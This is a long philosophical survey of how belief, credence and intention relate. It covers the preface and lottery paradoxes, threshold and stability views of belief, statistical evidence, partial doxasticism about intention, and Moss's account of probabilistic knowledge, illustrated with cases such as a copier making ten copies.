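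David Makinson introduced the preface paradox, which involves no game of chance, in 1965. Lai's *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox* gives the example of Anna, who has written a history book after years of study. She believes every claim in it, but she knows that she is fallible, so she also believes it contains a mistake. The copier with ten copies is not quite in this situation, because his credence that at least one is blank is only 0.26. With 76 independent copies, it would reach 0.9. He would then believe of each sheet that it was legible, and also believe that some sheet was not.

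Foley gave up the conjunction principle. Every belief carries a small risk of error, and these risks accumulate, so it can be rational to hold a large set of beliefs while knowing that they can't all be true. Lai argues, against the usual diagnosis, that none of the rational beliefs in the preface case are inconsistent. Lissia and Sprenger (2024), in *The Epistemic and the Deontic Preface Paradox*, take a middle course by restricting the rules for combining beliefs. They keep half of the Lockean thesis, so that high credence is enough for rational belief but not always necessary. The copier might therefore rationally believe that all ten copies are legible, at a credence of only 0.74.

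The paradox also arises for intentions. *A Preface Paradox for Intention* (Goldstein 2016) describes Sam, who spends a day on her New Year's resolutions and forms 100 carefully considered intentions for the coming year. Suppose that she is 97% confident of carrying out each one and that they are independent. Her credence that she will carry out all 100 is about 0.05. On the threshold view, she believes of each resolution that she will keep it, but she also believes that she will break at least one.

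This is awkward for anyone who thinks that intentions should agglomerate, meaning that someone who intends to do each of several things should intend to do them all. The principle explains what is wrong with intending to spend Saturday in Rome and also to spend it in Leeds. But if Sam has to intend to keep all 100 resolutions, she has to intend something she believes she won't do, which is close to irrational on Bratman's view and impossible on a doxastic one. Goldstein concludes that intentions do not have to agglomerate. This suits the threshold view, on which beliefs do not have to agglomerate either. But anyone who accepts his conclusion needs another explanation of what is wrong with the plans for Saturday. The obvious one is that nobody can be in Rome and Leeds all day, whereas Sam could keep all her resolutions, however unlikely that is.

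### Repairing the threshold

One way to revise the view is to let the threshold depend on what is at stake. Suppose the copier could check the stack and fix any blank sheet in five minutes, and that handing over a bad stack would mean 15 minutes' work for him later. At a credence of 0.74, he can expect to lose 0.26 × 15, or about four minutes, by not checking. That is less than the five minutes checking would take, so it makes sense for him to go ahead as though all ten copies were legible. The same holds for any credence above about 0.67. But if handing over a bad stack were as bad for him as losing 500 minutes, he would need a credence of at least 0.99. If believing something means being confident enough to rely on it, then at 0.74 he believes that he is making ten copies when the stakes are low but not when they are high.

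This explains why Thompson's copier under a mafia threat seems less entitled to say flatly that he is making ten copies. But if the threat takes away his belief, it also takes away his knowledge of what he is doing, which is strange because his pen, stack and confidence are the same as before. Some epistemologists accept that higher stakes can destroy knowledge in general, but this is harder to accept for knowledge of one's own actions, because people are often most careful and deliberate when a lot is at stake. A moving threshold also doesn't solve the lottery problem. Once the stakes fix the threshold, a large enough lottery will still make it rational to have confidence above that threshold that any given ticket will lose.

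Hannes Leitgeb tries to keep the conjunction principle by requiring stability as well as high credence. On his theory, all of a rational person's beliefs follow from a single strongest belief. The person's credence in that belief must be above 0.5 and must stay above 0.5 if they learn anything compatible with it. Since all the beliefs follow from one proposition, any conjunction of them follows from it too.

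The result for the copier is unexpected if the copies are independent and he distinguishes every possible combination of legible and blank sheets. His credence that all ten are legible is only 0.74, but anything he could learn that is compatible with all ten being legible can only rule out ways of failing, so it can never make him less confident. He may therefore believe that he is making ten copies. By contrast, "at least nine are legible" does not qualify as a strongest belief, although his credence in it is 0.97. If he learns that either the tenth sheet is the only blank one or at least two sheets are blank, his credence that at least nine are legible drops to about 0.40, even though what he learned is compatible with it.

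If the copier thinks 0.74 is too low for belief, the next strongest belief available to him is that at least two copies are legible. He would then have to stop believing of any particular copy that it is legible. So he cannot believe this of each copy while remaining undecided about whether all ten are legible. If he were only 93% confident in each copy, his credence that all ten are legible would be 0.48, and he could not believe of any particular copy that it is legible.

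Leitgeb's condition also solves the lottery paradox, provided the person treats each ticket's winning as a separate possibility. They then cannot believe that any particular ticket will lose. But if Lottie thinks only about whether her own ticket will win, she can believe that it will lose, because her confidence of 0.9999 is stable. So what someone may believe depends on how finely they divide up the possibilities, which Leitgeb accepts.

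Others keep the conjunction principle by raising the threshold to 1. If the copier is certain of each copy, he is certain of all ten. But people are certain of very little, so they would believe very little. Roger Clarke answers that credence varies with context. *Belief, Certainty and Vagueness* describes his proposal, before rejecting it, as the view that a person's credence in something can be 1 in one context and lower in another, with no change in the evidence. While the copier is absorbed in writing and isn't considering that a sheet might come out blank, he may be certain that he is making ten copies. When a colleague asks whether the bottom one will be readable, he has to take that possibility seriously, and his credence falls to 0.97 for each copy and 0.74 for all ten.

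This seems true to experience, since people lose confidence when someone raises a doubt. But Davidson's copier doubts his success *while* he is writing, without any colleague to prompt him. He is not certain in his own context, so he still lacks the belief on Clarke's proposal. The proposal also implies that two men with the same skill and evidence could differ in whether they know what they are doing, just because one of them is worrying about blank sheets.

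A simpler suggestion is that belief doesn't require much confidence. Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre (2016), in *Belief is weak*, argue that the everyday notion of belief is weak in this sense, and that someone can be entitled to believe something without being entitled to assert it. Part of their evidence is that "I don't believe it will rain" usually means that the speaker believes it won't, whereas "I'm not certain it will rain" doesn't mean that the speaker is certain it won't. In this respect "believe" behaves like "think" and "is likely", which are weak expressions. Clarke, in *Strong Belief is Ordinary*, replies that the ordinary concept of belief is stronger than such linguistic tests suggest.

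If Hawthorne and colleagues are right, a credence only a little above 0.5 might count as belief, and the copier's credence of 0.74 would be enough for him to believe that he is making ten copies. Many of the agents in the previous section would still lack even this weak belief. Ticha, for example, puts her chance of making the shot at about 25%. Anscombe was also interested in a stronger kind of belief than this. When someone asks the painter what he is doing, he says flatly that he is painting the shutters green. If belief is weak, the copier may believe that he is making ten copies and still not be entitled to say so without hedging.

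### Knowing only one's track record

The repairs so far either change how much credence belief requires or add another condition that the credence must meet. Buchak argues that no such repair can work, because belief and credence respond to different features of the evidence. Jackson points out that most evidence supports both, but purely statistical evidence creates a problem for the threshold view.

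Buchak begins with an example that legal scholars often discuss. A bus hits a car late at night, and the only evidence of who owns the bus is that it was blue and that one company runs 80% of the city's blue buses. Most courts would not find against the company on that evidence alone. In a companion case, two companies run equal numbers of green buses, and a witness who is right 75% of the time identifies one of them. The court might well find against that company, although the probability is lower. Buchak thinks our beliefs follow the same pattern. Anyone who thinks 75% is too low for belief can raise the figures to 95% for the statistics and 90% for the witness. A threshold low enough to allow belief in the witness case would also allow it in the statistical case.

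Buchak's next example comes from outside the courts. Someone's phone disappears from a room where only Jake and Barbara were present. Suppose that men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. The owner should then be about 91% confident that Jake took it, and would be wise to bet on it. But if the owner accused him, he could fairly complain that her evidence was about men in general and not about him. If instead men and women were equally likely to steal, and a 90% reliable witness reported seeing Jake take the phone, the owner could reasonably believe that he did. Buchak suggests that the difference is causal, because if Jake is guilty, his theft caused the witness's report but not the fact that he is a man.

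A defender of the threshold view might look for this difference elsewhere in a person's credences, perhaps in how easily new evidence would change them. Buchak tests this idea with the bus example. Suppose a new witness, who is right 75% of the time, names the other company. The credence based on statistics falls from 0.80 to 0.57, and the one based on the first witness falls from 0.75 to 0.50, so the statistical credence is no easier to change. More generally, probabilities measure how strongly two things are correlated, not whether one causes the other.

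A person can even lose a belief as she becomes more confident in it. Kelly, a game show contestant, thinks that another contestant will choose the winner and that this contestant hates her. She is 95% confident that she won't win, and she believes it. Then she learns that the winner will be drawn at random from 100 tickets. Her confidence rises to 99%, but now she believes only that she will *almost certainly* not win. If Buchak is right about Kelly, belief cannot be credence above a threshold, because a rising credence does not drop below a threshold it has already passed. Letting the threshold vary with the stakes doesn't help, since the prize is the same throughout.

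*Belief, Credence and Statistical Evidence* (2020) defends a threshold for rational belief and argues that non-statistical evidence also has greater weight in determining how confident it is rational to be. This extra weight could lower the credence based on statistics when someone has both kinds of evidence. It is less clear how it would help with Kelly, who ends up with only the odds of a fair draw. One can still reject Buchak's judgement about Kelly and say that Kelly believes she will lose. Buchak claims only that statistical evidence *sometimes* justifies high credence without justifying belief.

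Her argument matters for self-knowledge because people can have statistical evidence about themselves. Suppose a nurse tells Setiya's patient, whose hand is numb and out of sight, that he has tried to clench his fist 100 times under this anaesthetic and that it closed 97 times. He tries again, now 97% confident that his fist is closing. On the threshold view, he believes that it is. If Buchak is right, he may be entitled to believe only that there is a 97% chance that it is. His record would be the same if this attempt had failed, whereas a normal hand would feel different if the fingers had not moved.

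Unlike the figures used against Jake, the patient's figures are about the patient himself, and they are evidence of an ability that he may be using at this moment. So his case for belief is better than the phone owner's, and Buchak's cautious claim does not rule it out. But even if he is entitled to believe that his fist is closing, the nurse has seen the same record and can believe it on the same grounds. His belief would be a prediction that anyone with the record could make, so it would not be what Anscombe meant by practical knowledge. A copier who can feel how hard he is pressing has something more, because what he feels depends on what he is doing this time.

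The patient's 97% credence may still be all he needs to act. Buchak thinks decision theory, which weights the value of each outcome by the agent's credence in it, explains very well what it is reasonable to do when the consequences fall mainly on oneself. She thinks we need belief for other purposes, especially blaming people. So the patient could sensibly use his credence to decide whether to squeeze again, without a belief about what his hand is doing.

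### Whether people have credences at all

Richard Holton's more basic objection is that people mostly do not form credences, so a threshold has nothing to apply to. Keeping track of a credence in every proposition, and updating them all on new evidence, would be far beyond our powers of memory and reasoning. He thinks we manage by treating most questions as closed. He cites experiments in which people read that an animal in a story was *probably* a dog. When asked how likely it was to chew slippers, they gave much the same answer as people who had read that it was a dog.

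Holton accepts that we think about probabilities, but he thinks that we do so by having outright beliefs about them. English speakers say "I believe there's a 90% chance that she'll come", but they don't say "I believe to the 90% level that she'll come". He also points to a survey in which experienced doctors had to work out how likely a woman with a positive mammogram was to have breast cancer. Fewer than one in ten got the answer right when the information came as conditional probabilities, such as the probability of a positive result given cancer. About half did when it came as numbers of women. Holton argues that if people reasoned with credences, the first format should have been easier, because it provides the degrees of confidence they need. The results make more sense if the doctors were doing ordinary arithmetic, which is simpler with whole numbers of women.

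Holton describes cases of doubt using a state he calls partial belief. Someone partially believes a thing if they treat both its truth and its falsehood as live possibilities, and believes it outright if they treat only its truth as one. On this account the copier need not have a credence of 0.74 or any other number. He takes seriously both that the bottom sheet will be legible and that it won't, and he may keep some spare paper within reach. He could do the multiplication if he knew the figures, but it doesn't describe his state of mind.

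Credence theorists can reply that the doctors' mistakes show only that people are bad at explicit calculation. Someone can be more confident of one thing than another without being able to put a number on either, just as they can be warmer than they were an hour ago without knowing their temperature. In Clarke and Staffel's exchange, *Are Credences Different from Beliefs?* (2022), Clarke argues that credence is a technical concept that generalises the ordinary concept of belief, as ellipses generalise circles. If so, it doesn't matter that English has no everyday phrase for a 90% belief. Staffel replies that we should distinguish mental states from the models that represent them. Her distinction also weakens Holton's objection, because a model can use exact numbers to represent a state that isn't exact.

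Partial belief, as Holton defines it, is also too coarse to explain everything the copier does. If he thinks the bottom sheet will very probably be legible, he might keep one spare sheet beside him, but if he thinks the chances are no better than even, he might keep several or make the copies in two batches. In both cases he treats success and failure as live possibilities. Holton could say that the copier acts on outright beliefs about his chances, which would bring his view close to the belief-first view. But people sometimes act on differences in confidence that they have never put into words, even to themselves. Holton grants that children and animals can be more or less confident without understanding probability, and that a person who begins to doubt a friend may confide in him less freely without having any number in mind.

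Graded confidence of this kind is enough for the vague version of the threshold view that Foley defended, but it doesn't settle a case like the copier's at 0.89 or 0.91. If his confidence has no exact value, there may be no fact about whether it has reached the threshold, and so no fact about whether he believes that he is making ten copies.

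## Intentions that include only partial confidence

The copier clearly intends to make ten copies, even when it is unclear whether he believes that he is making them. This is awkward for doxasticism, the view that intending includes outright belief. A natural response is to say that intending includes only some degree of confidence. What doxasticists would lose by this change depends on why they required belief.

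### Intentions as beliefs

The boldest doxasticists say that an intention simply is a belief. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing*, call this view strong cognitivism. They hold that to intend to do something is to believe that one will do it, on the basis of practical reasoning, the kind that settles what to do. They borrow an example from Anscombe. A student who says "I am going to fail this exam" may have concluded this from how little she has studied, or she may have decided to fail in order to impress someone. She believes the same thing either way. But if she has decided to fail, she holds the belief because failing seems worthwhile, and that makes it an intention. (How such a belief could be justified is a separate problem.)

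One of Marušić and Schwenkler's arguments concerns how people answer questions about their own future. Daniel's friend wants to share a hotel room at a wedding and asks whether he will be there. He thinks about whether he would enjoy it, what it would cost and whether he ought to go, rather than looking for evidence of how likely he is to go. His friend asked about a matter of fact, and he answers her by making up his mind. Following Richard Moran, Marušić and Schwenkler say that the question whether he *will* go is "transparent" to the question whether *to* go. If his intention to go is his belief that he will, we should expect this. Otherwise, it seems he must first decide to go and then infer from his decision that he will be there.

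Marušić and Schwenkler also appeal to how people express intentions. We usually announce an intention by stating what we will do, as in "I will go to Peter's party", and a flat statement normally expresses a belief. Davidson had suggested that the statement, rather than the intention, may commit the speaker to the belief. Marušić and Schwenkler reply that it would then be unclear how anyone could express an intention rather than a related belief. They don't think "I intend to go" solves this problem, because it usually signals a reservation, much as "I believe it's raining" does.

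*Why Cognitivism?*, a critical study of these arguments, defends Davidson's suggestion with a test. "It is raining, but I don't believe it is" is as absurd to think as it is to say. So is "If only Arsenal would win the league! But I don't want them to", because hoping for something includes wanting it. If intending included believing, it should be equally absurd to decide to do something without believing that one will. Bratman's cyclist seems to be in this position, and his state of mind is not clearly absurd. It would still be odd for him to say "I am going to stop at the bookshop, but I don't believe I will", but perhaps only because we expect people who say what they will do to believe it. The test won't persuade a doxasticist, who will deny that the cyclist has decided without believing. But it shows that we can't settle the matter just from how people talk.

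The argument from planning is harder to set aside. Petra intends to be in Paris in February, so she arranges to meet friends there rather than in New York and books a bike tour to Versailles. This makes sense if she believes she will be in Paris, but it is puzzling if she thinks that is an open question. Wanting to be there, however badly, would not commit her to either arrangement.

Bratman agrees that people plan on the basis of such beliefs, but he thinks the belief is separate from the intention and that people normally infer it from having the intention. In *Planning on a Prior Intention*, Alonso (2020) discusses a challenge to this position from David Velleman, who asks why anyone should plan on his being in Chicago if he himself is agnostic about it. *Why Cognitivism?* answers that other people can plan on it because he has told them he will be there. This doesn't explain how Velleman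 himself can plan on it, since he didn't learn of his intention by being told.

None of these arguments requires the intention to be the belief. In *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, Clark holds that intending to do something always involves believing that one will do it, but that the belief is not part of the intention. He compares this to a planet, which must orbit a star although the star is not part of it. If someone intends to sleep in the parlour and ends up sleeping in the attic, his belief about where he would sleep was false, but it is odd to call his intention false.

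Clark also thinks that someone can believe they will do something without intending to do it. He uses Sarah Paul's example of a woman, modelled on Anna Karenina, who decides to end an affair although her passion is too strong for her even to try. Clark says she believes she will end it but doesn't intend to. Marušić and Schwenkler reply that she doesn't believe it either, since she doesn't treat it as settled in the rest of her planning. Whoever is right about her, Clark has the same difficulty with the cyclist as they do, because he also thinks that nobody can intend to do something without believing they will.

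### Doubt as weak or conditional belief

Marušić and Schwenkler accept that people doubt whether they will do what they intend. They say that in such cases both the intention and the belief are partial, either because the person has not completely made up their mind or because what they intend is conditional.

On one view, a weak intention to do something is also a weak belief that one will do it. Annie, for example, intends to go to Peter's party but may end up watching Netflix, so her weak intention to go is also a weak belief that she will. Jack likewise has a weak belief when he tells a tourist that he believes the cathedral is to the right but isn't sure. On this view, a weak belief is not a credence, because Jack's belief is true or false, depending on where the cathedral is, whereas a credence can only be more or less accurate.

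Petra, by contrast, may be fully resolved to fly to Paris and still doubt that she will, because the airline workers may go on strike. Marušić and Schwenkler say she intends, and believes outright, that she will fly if there is no strike. This fits her behaviour, since she won't book a hotel room she can't cancel. They distinguish a strike, which would prevent her from flying, from flu, which would lead her to choose not to fly. They extend this account to the agent's own failures. Isaac, an accurate but imperfect basketball player, intends to make a free throw provided he doesn't shoot it wrongly. Bratman's cyclist intends to stop at the bookshop provided he doesn't lapse into riding on automatic pilot.

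Beliefs like Isaac's are too easy to have. He can be sure that he will make the shot unless he shoots it wrongly whether he makes 90% of his free throws or 9%, so the belief gives him almost no information about what will happen. It also doesn't match his intention, because if he shoots badly and misses, he has failed to do what he intended even though his conditional belief was not false. Marušić and Schwenkler could reply that an intention lapses when its condition fails, as a conditional bet does. That is plausible for Petra if there is a strike, but not for Isaac, who took the shot and missed it.

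Weak belief doesn't fit every case of doubt either. If Jack thought the cathedral was more likely to be on the left, he wouldn't believe, even weakly, that it was on the right. Similarly, a rescuer who thinks she will probably fail doesn't weakly believe that she will succeed. Unlike Annie, she has completely made up her mind, so her intention isn't weak even though her confidence is partial.

### How much confidence an intention needs

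Partial doxasticism is designed for people like the rescuer. On this view, an intention includes a credence that one will do the thing, and the credence can be lower than belief requires. Alonso (2020), in *The Limits of Partial Doxasticism*, formulates the view using a second threshold, which we can call c. A person S intends to do A only if

Cr(S will do A) > c

where c is lower than t, the threshold for belief.

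David Pears set c at zero. He observed that people can intend to do things they consider extremely difficult, such as climbing Mount Everest, so the credence an intention involves "may vary from minimal upwards". But he thought that people could not form an intention if they believed it had no chance of success.

Kieran Setiya holds that someone who intends to do something is, at a minimum, more confident that they will do it than they would otherwise be. The rescuer's credence that she will save the man might rise from 0.05 to 0.4 when she decides to act. But deciding to do something can't always raise this confidence. Schwenkler points out that someone might say "I am going to be at the conference" because he expects people to take him there by force. If he is already certain that he will be there and then decides to go willingly, the decision can't make him more confident. Setiya can allow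 for this because he sometimes requires only that the person either believes outright that they will do it or is more confident than they would otherwise be. According to *Why Cognitivism?*, he also allows a third alternative, that the person believes they are taking some means towards doing it.

Neither Pears's condition nor Setiya's is enough for an intention. Someone who buys a lottery ticket raises her chance of winning from zero to one in a million, but she does not intend to win. So some other part of an intention must distinguish it from hope.

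Alonso compares three values for c. The table applies them to the rescuer, who puts her chances at two in five, and to Ticha, the basketball player who puts her chance of making a shot at about 25%.

| Intending requires a credence above | Rescuer (0.4) | Ticha (0.25) | Credence in failure must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | can intend | can intend | 1 |
| 0.33 | can intend | cannot intend | 0.67 |
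| 0.5 | cannot intend | cannot intend | 0.5 |

A threshold of 0.5 would defeat the purpose of the view, since it excludes the rescuer. The figure of 0.33 comes from a traditional idea that someone who suspends judgement has a middling credence, between about a third and two thirds. But people may suspend judgement outside that range. Williamson's Lottie has a credence of 0.9999 that her ticket will lose, and she suspends judgement about whether it will. And Ticha surely intends to make the shot, whatever we call her doubt. To include everyone, the threshold may have to be very close to zero. Anscombe, for example, describes a man who is as certain as he can be that he will break down under torture, but is determined not to.

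Davidson agreed with Pears that nobody can intend to do something without some credence that they will do it. But he thought this credence was a precondition of the intention, not part of it. The intention itself, he thought, was more like a judgement that the action is desirable. He considered this disagreement with Pears minor, because they both rejected the much stronger claim that intending requires belief or certainty. Alonso replies that the disagreement matters because it determines whether an intention is purely a matter of wanting and resolving or is also partly a view about the future.

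Whether confidence is part of an intention or only a precondition for it also affects what self-knowledge the intention brings. If confidence is part of an intention, then anyone who forms an intention has a view about what they will do. If it is only a precondition, that view may have come from somewhere else, such as evidence about similar attempts. Setiya's version is hard to recast as a precondition, because he identifies the relevant confidence by comparing how confident someone is with the intention to how confident they would be without it.

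### Planning on a trip to New York

Alonso thinks partial doxasticists have paid too little attention to planning. He is interested in plans that can succeed only if the person first carries out an earlier intention. For example, a man who intends to visit New York next weekend may then plan a walk in Central Park and dinner with an old friend, neither of which will happen unless he gets to New York.

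Some plans, unlike the man's plan to have dinner in New York, don't depend on success in this way. Alfred Mele imagines the basketball player Joe Dumars at the free-throw line with three seconds left and his team four points behind. Dumars intends to carry out his part of the team's plan, although he thinks it will probably fail, and he also intends to explain the plan in an interview after the game. His doubts don't matter to the interview plan, since he can give the interview even if the team loses.

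If the man believes outright that he will be in New York, his planning is easy to explain, because believing something includes being disposed to reason from it. Suppose instead that his credence is only 0.4. His credence that he will not be there should then be 0.6, so other things being equal, he will be more disposed to plan on being at home, where he could fix the garage door, than on being in New York. A credence of 0.4 that he will be there therefore doesn't by itself dispose him to plan on it.

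A defender of partial doxasticism could add that the agent cares much more about seeing his friend than about the door. Suppose the dinner would be worth 10 to him and a working door 3, and that he would lose nothing by planning for the wrong place. The expected value of planning the dinner is 0.4 × 10 = 4, and that of planning the repair is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. If the dinner were worth only 4, the expected value of planning it would fall to 1.6, and he would do better to plan the repair. So he may have good reason to plan on being in New York at a credence of 0.4, but the reason depends on his values as well as his credence.

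Alonso argues that this addition gives up the explanation that partial doxasticism was supposed to provide. The calculation can show that it makes sense for the man to plan on being in New York, but *to plan on it* is to take it for granted. When he looks for a restaurant near the park, he reasons as though he will be there and does not multiply the walking distance by 0.4. His credence and his values have led him to adopt a further, all-or-nothing attitude, and he plans on the basis of that attitude rather than the credence.

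At a credence of 0.4, this attitude can hardly be belief. It also depends partly on how much he wants to see his friend, whereas on most accounts only evidence can support a belief. And he may never form it, because he could intend to go and have the credence, yet fail to compare the dinner with the garage door or to draw the conclusion. Setiya himself objects to accounts on which a belief about one's action depends on an inference one might not make. Raising c doesn't help, because someone with a credence of 0.55 isn't disposed to take the trip for granted either. On doxasticism, by contrast, anyone who has the intention already has the belief they need for planning.

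The argument depends on whether people must take anything for granted when they plan. A decision theorist could say that they don't, and that the man who books a table is only betting on a probability of 0.4. Alonso admits that he has not ruled this out and has only shifted the burden of proof. But planning a whole life this way would be very hard. Someone with ten uncertain intentions, each of which might succeed or fail, would have 1,024 combinations of outcomes to consider. People cope by treating most of their intentions as settled. They need not treat all of them that way, and the rescuer, for example, may be wise not to book a celebration.

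### Planning for both outcomes

When people are in doubt, they often plan for both success and failure. Bratman calls this conditional planning. Someone unsure whether he will get to Chicago can plan to see a Bulls game if he does and to cook dinner at home if he doesn't, without assuming either outcome.

Alonso replies that this gives partial doxasticism no advantage over views on which an intention includes no credence, since Bratman, who holds such a view, can explain conditional planning just as well. Alonso is right about the structure of the two plans, but the traveller must also decide how much to spend on each. At a credence of 0.9 he might buy an expensive ticket for the game, whereas at 0.2 he would probably wait and see. His credence explains this difference well, but it does so wherever it comes from, so the difference isn't evidence that the credence is part of his intention.

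John Brunero suggests that people can plan "in light of the probability" that they will carry out an intention. Alonso asks what premise they use in such planning. If the premise is that they have a 70% chance of carrying out the intention, they are planning on an outright belief about a probability, and Brunero hasn't explained how this differs from ordinary planning on a belief.

On Moon and Jackson's belief-first view, to have a credence of 0.4 in being in New York is to believe outright that the probability of being there is 0.4. That belief would give the man a fixed premise after all, but the premise would be that he might well not be there. This is a reason to choose a restaurant with a generous cancellation policy. It doesn't explain how he can take the trip for granted while he chooses one.

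### Intending at 0.3 and expecting failure at 0.7

Doxasticists also hoped to explain why some combinations of intention and belief are irrational. There is nothing wrong with imagining rain while believing that it is sunny, but someone who intends to finish a job today while believing that she won't seems irrational. Doxasticists can say that she contradicts herself, because intending to finish involves believing that she will.

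Suppose an agent intends to finish a task and has a credence of 0.3 that she will. If her credences obey the laws of probability, she has a credence of 0.7 that she won't, and the two credences are consistent. But if belief is credence of at least 0.7, she believes that she will fail. So a partial doxasticist who accepts this threshold view seems to have to say that someone can be perfectly rational while intending to do something and believing that she won't do it.

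How serious this is depends on both thresholds. Intending to do A requires a credence above c that one will, and believing that one won't requires a credence of at least t that one won't. A person with both attitudes therefore has two credences that add up to more than c + t. If

c + t ≥ 1

they add up to more than 1, which the laws of probability forbid. In that case partial doxasticists can explain what is wrong with the combination much as doxasticists do, with probabilistic coherence in place of consistency. If t is 0.9, c has to be at least 0.1, which still allows the rescuer and Ticha to have their intentions. The cost is that Anscombe's man, who is almost certain that he will break down, doesn't count as intending not to. If instead belief is weak, as Hawthorne and colleagues argue, and needs only a credence a little above 0.5, then c must be nearly 0.5 as well, and the rescuer no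 longer intends to save anyone.

Coherence can't explain what is wrong with conflicting intentions, such as a plan to spend Saturday in Rome and another to spend it in Leeds. A coherent person's credences in the two outcomes can't add up to more than 1, but they can both be 0.45. To forbid the pair of intentions, c would have to be at least 0.5, which would again exclude the rescuer. Coherence does give the right result for Sam's 100 resolutions, since she can coherently be confident of keeping each of them and doubt that she will keep them all.

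The view has the same trouble with means and ends. If Petra is sure that she can't get to Paris without a ticket, and her credence in getting there is 0.4, coherence requires her to be at least 0.4 confident that she will have a ticket. She might meet this requirement because a friend has half-promised her one. Coherence doesn't require her to do anything to get one.

Alonso also worries about the source of these norms. Doxasticists wanted to explain norms of intention by norms of belief, which rest on evidence and truth. But it is controversial whether evidence and truth alone can justify the laws of probability as norms for credence. One well-known defence is that a person who violates these laws will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, which looks like a practical consideration.

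### Partial intentions

Perhaps the plans for Saturday are wrong only if the person fully intends both. Goldstein argues that intentions themselves come in degrees that obey the probability calculus. On his account, someone intends to do something to the degree that they have the dispositions that go with fully intending it. A person could then half-intend to go to Rome and half-intend to go to Leeds.

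Richard Holton had already proposed a notion of partial intention, on which a person holds a plan tentatively, with others in reserve. Suppose a man finds a fallen tree across his drive. He plans to lever it aside with a crowbar, but he doubts that it will move, so he also arranges to borrow a saw. His plans are consistent, even though he won't need the saw if the crowbar works. Holton says that the man only partially intends each plan, just as he only partially believes that each will work. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Holton's 2009 book, *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Holton thinks that an intention entails at most a partial belief that one will succeed.

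Holton's view is not quite partial doxasticism, because his partial beliefs are not credences and he doesn't think that belief is part of what an intention is. Summarising his 2008 paper on the subject, he concludes that the main relations between intention and belief are "normative and not essential". So a person whose intentions don't fit their beliefs may be open to criticism, but still has those intentions.

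Critics reply that we can describe the man with the tree without introducing a new kind of intention. He may *fully* intend to clear the drive with the crowbar if he can and with the saw if he can't. That seems a better description, because he isn't half-hearted about anything. The same kind of description fits the plans for Saturday. If a woman wants to see her sister, who will be in either Rome or Leeds, she can book a refundable ticket to each city and fully intend to go wherever her sister is. Holton's partial intentions also don't explain how Bratman's cyclist can intend to stop at the bookshop while doubting that he will, because stopping there is his only plan.

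### Relying on success and knowing what one is doing

Alonso proposes that people can plan on doing something without believing that they will. He calls the attitude they need for this reliance. The man who looks for a restaurant near Central Park relies on being in New York, and this can make sense at a credence of 0.4 because the dinner matters so much to him. Reliance is all-or-nothing, like belief, but practical considerations can support it. Alonso thinks this answers Velleman's challenge because it explains how someone can plan on an intention even when he is agnostic about carrying it out.

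If Alonso is right, the attitude people rely on in planning need not be the one by which they know what they are doing. The man relies on being in New York without knowing that he will be there. So evidence that planning requires an all-or-nothing attitude is not evidence that self-knowledge requires one.

People sometimes know what they are doing without making any further plans. Velleman imagines a person who is offered a platter of cookies and forms an intention to take one. As she reaches, she knows that she is taking a cookie, but she bases no other plans on it. Alonso would say that she *could* have done so, since he thinks that any intention can in principle support further planning. But this possibility doesn't seem to explain how she knows what her hand is doing.

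Plans also usually depend on what someone will have done, while practical knowledge is primarily about what they are doing. The painter's doubt about finishing by nightfall limits what he can plan, but he still knows that he is painting the shutters.

Intention and belief are harder to separate in a longer activity. Vashti can't fold the egg whites into her soufflé until she has whisked them, and she can't whisk them until she has separated the eggs. While she is cracking the first egg, her plan already assumes that she will have done these things. On Anscombe's view, the order of means and ends in Vashti's activity depends on how she understands it, so someone who took nothing for granted about the next few minutes might not be able to make a soufflé intentionally at all. But it could be enough for her to rely on each step without knowing that she will complete it, just as she can lay the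 table on the assumption that the soufflé will rise without knowing that it will.

Alonso treats planning and self-knowledge as separate tests of what an intention includes. Even doxasticists accept that believing one will do something is not enough for knowing it, so they too need something besides the intention to explain that knowledge. If Alonso's objection works, it shows that credence can't explain how people plan on the basis of their intentions, but credence could still have a place in their knowledge of what they are doing.

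The rescuer's credence of 0.4 also affects how she acts. She takes a second rope and asks someone to call for help before she starts, whereas at 0.95 she might have gone straight down. So her confidence is about her own action and helps to guide it, even though she can't take success for granted. But knowledge has to be true, and Marušić and Schwenkler say that a credence can't be true or false.

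## Whether a credence can amount to knowledge

If a credence can't be true or false, it can't be knowledge. Most epistemologists have assumed that a credence can't be knowledge. They agree that being 80% confident of something can be reasonable or unreasonable, but they reserve knowledge for outright belief. Pavese (2020), in *Probabilistic Knowledge in Action*, calls it a standard assumption that someone who only partially believes something can't thereby know it. If that is right, the rescuer who puts her chances at 0.4 has an opinion about whether she will save the man, but no knowledge.

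The philosopher Sarah Moss argued in *Epistemology Formalized* (2013) that credences can be knowledge just as outright beliefs can, and she defended the idea at length in her book *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018). One of her examples is a credence of 0.4 that it is raining outside. Someone with that credence does not know that it is raining, but if her credence is knowledge, she knows how likely rain is.

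### A seat on the 8:05

Maya takes the same train every weekday, and today she is 80% confident that she will find a free seat. For this credence to be knowledge, it has to be true. Moss explains what that means by starting from how people report such states. We say that Maya thinks a free seat is likely, and what she thinks is true if a free seat is likely. So her 80% credence is true if a free seat is 80% likely. It can be true even if the train is full, just as a forecaster who gave rain a 20% chance was not necessarily wrong if it rained.

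Maya's credence is justified because it rests on two years of catching this train. Her brother is equally confident, but only because he hates standing, so his credence is not justified.

Maya's credence is safe if she could not easily have had it when a seat wasn't likely. Suppose the railway company nearly ran a train half the usual length this morning. If it had, a seat would have been unlikely, but Maya would have been just as confident, so her credence is not safe and does not amount to knowledge. Moss also holds that probabilistic knowledge is sensitive, so Maya's credence amounts to knowledge only if she would have been less confident had a seat not been likely.

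Luck can also prevent a true and justified credence from being knowledge. Epistemologists call similar examples about outright belief Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier. Suppose Maya gets her 80% from an app that shows how full each train is. The app has frozen and is showing yesterday's figures, but by coincidence today's train is exactly as full. Her credence is true, and she had good reason to trust the app, but she does not know how likely she is to get a seat.

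An exact credence is hard to keep safe. The likelihood of a seat could easily have been 79%, and Maya would not have noticed. She can much more easily know that a seat is more likely than not, or at least 70% likely.

### What the credence is about

Moss also claims that the probability is part of what Maya believes, rather than a measure of how strongly she believes it. On the usual view, Maya has a partial attitude towards a simple proposition, that there will be a free seat. Moss models probabilistic contents with probability spaces. A probability space consists of a range of possibilities, the propositions that distinguish them, and the probabilities assigned to those propositions. The content that a free seat is more likely than not is the set of all spaces that give a free seat a probability above 0.5. Maya believes this content if her credences fit it. She does not need any beliefs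 about objective chances, her evidence or her own mind.

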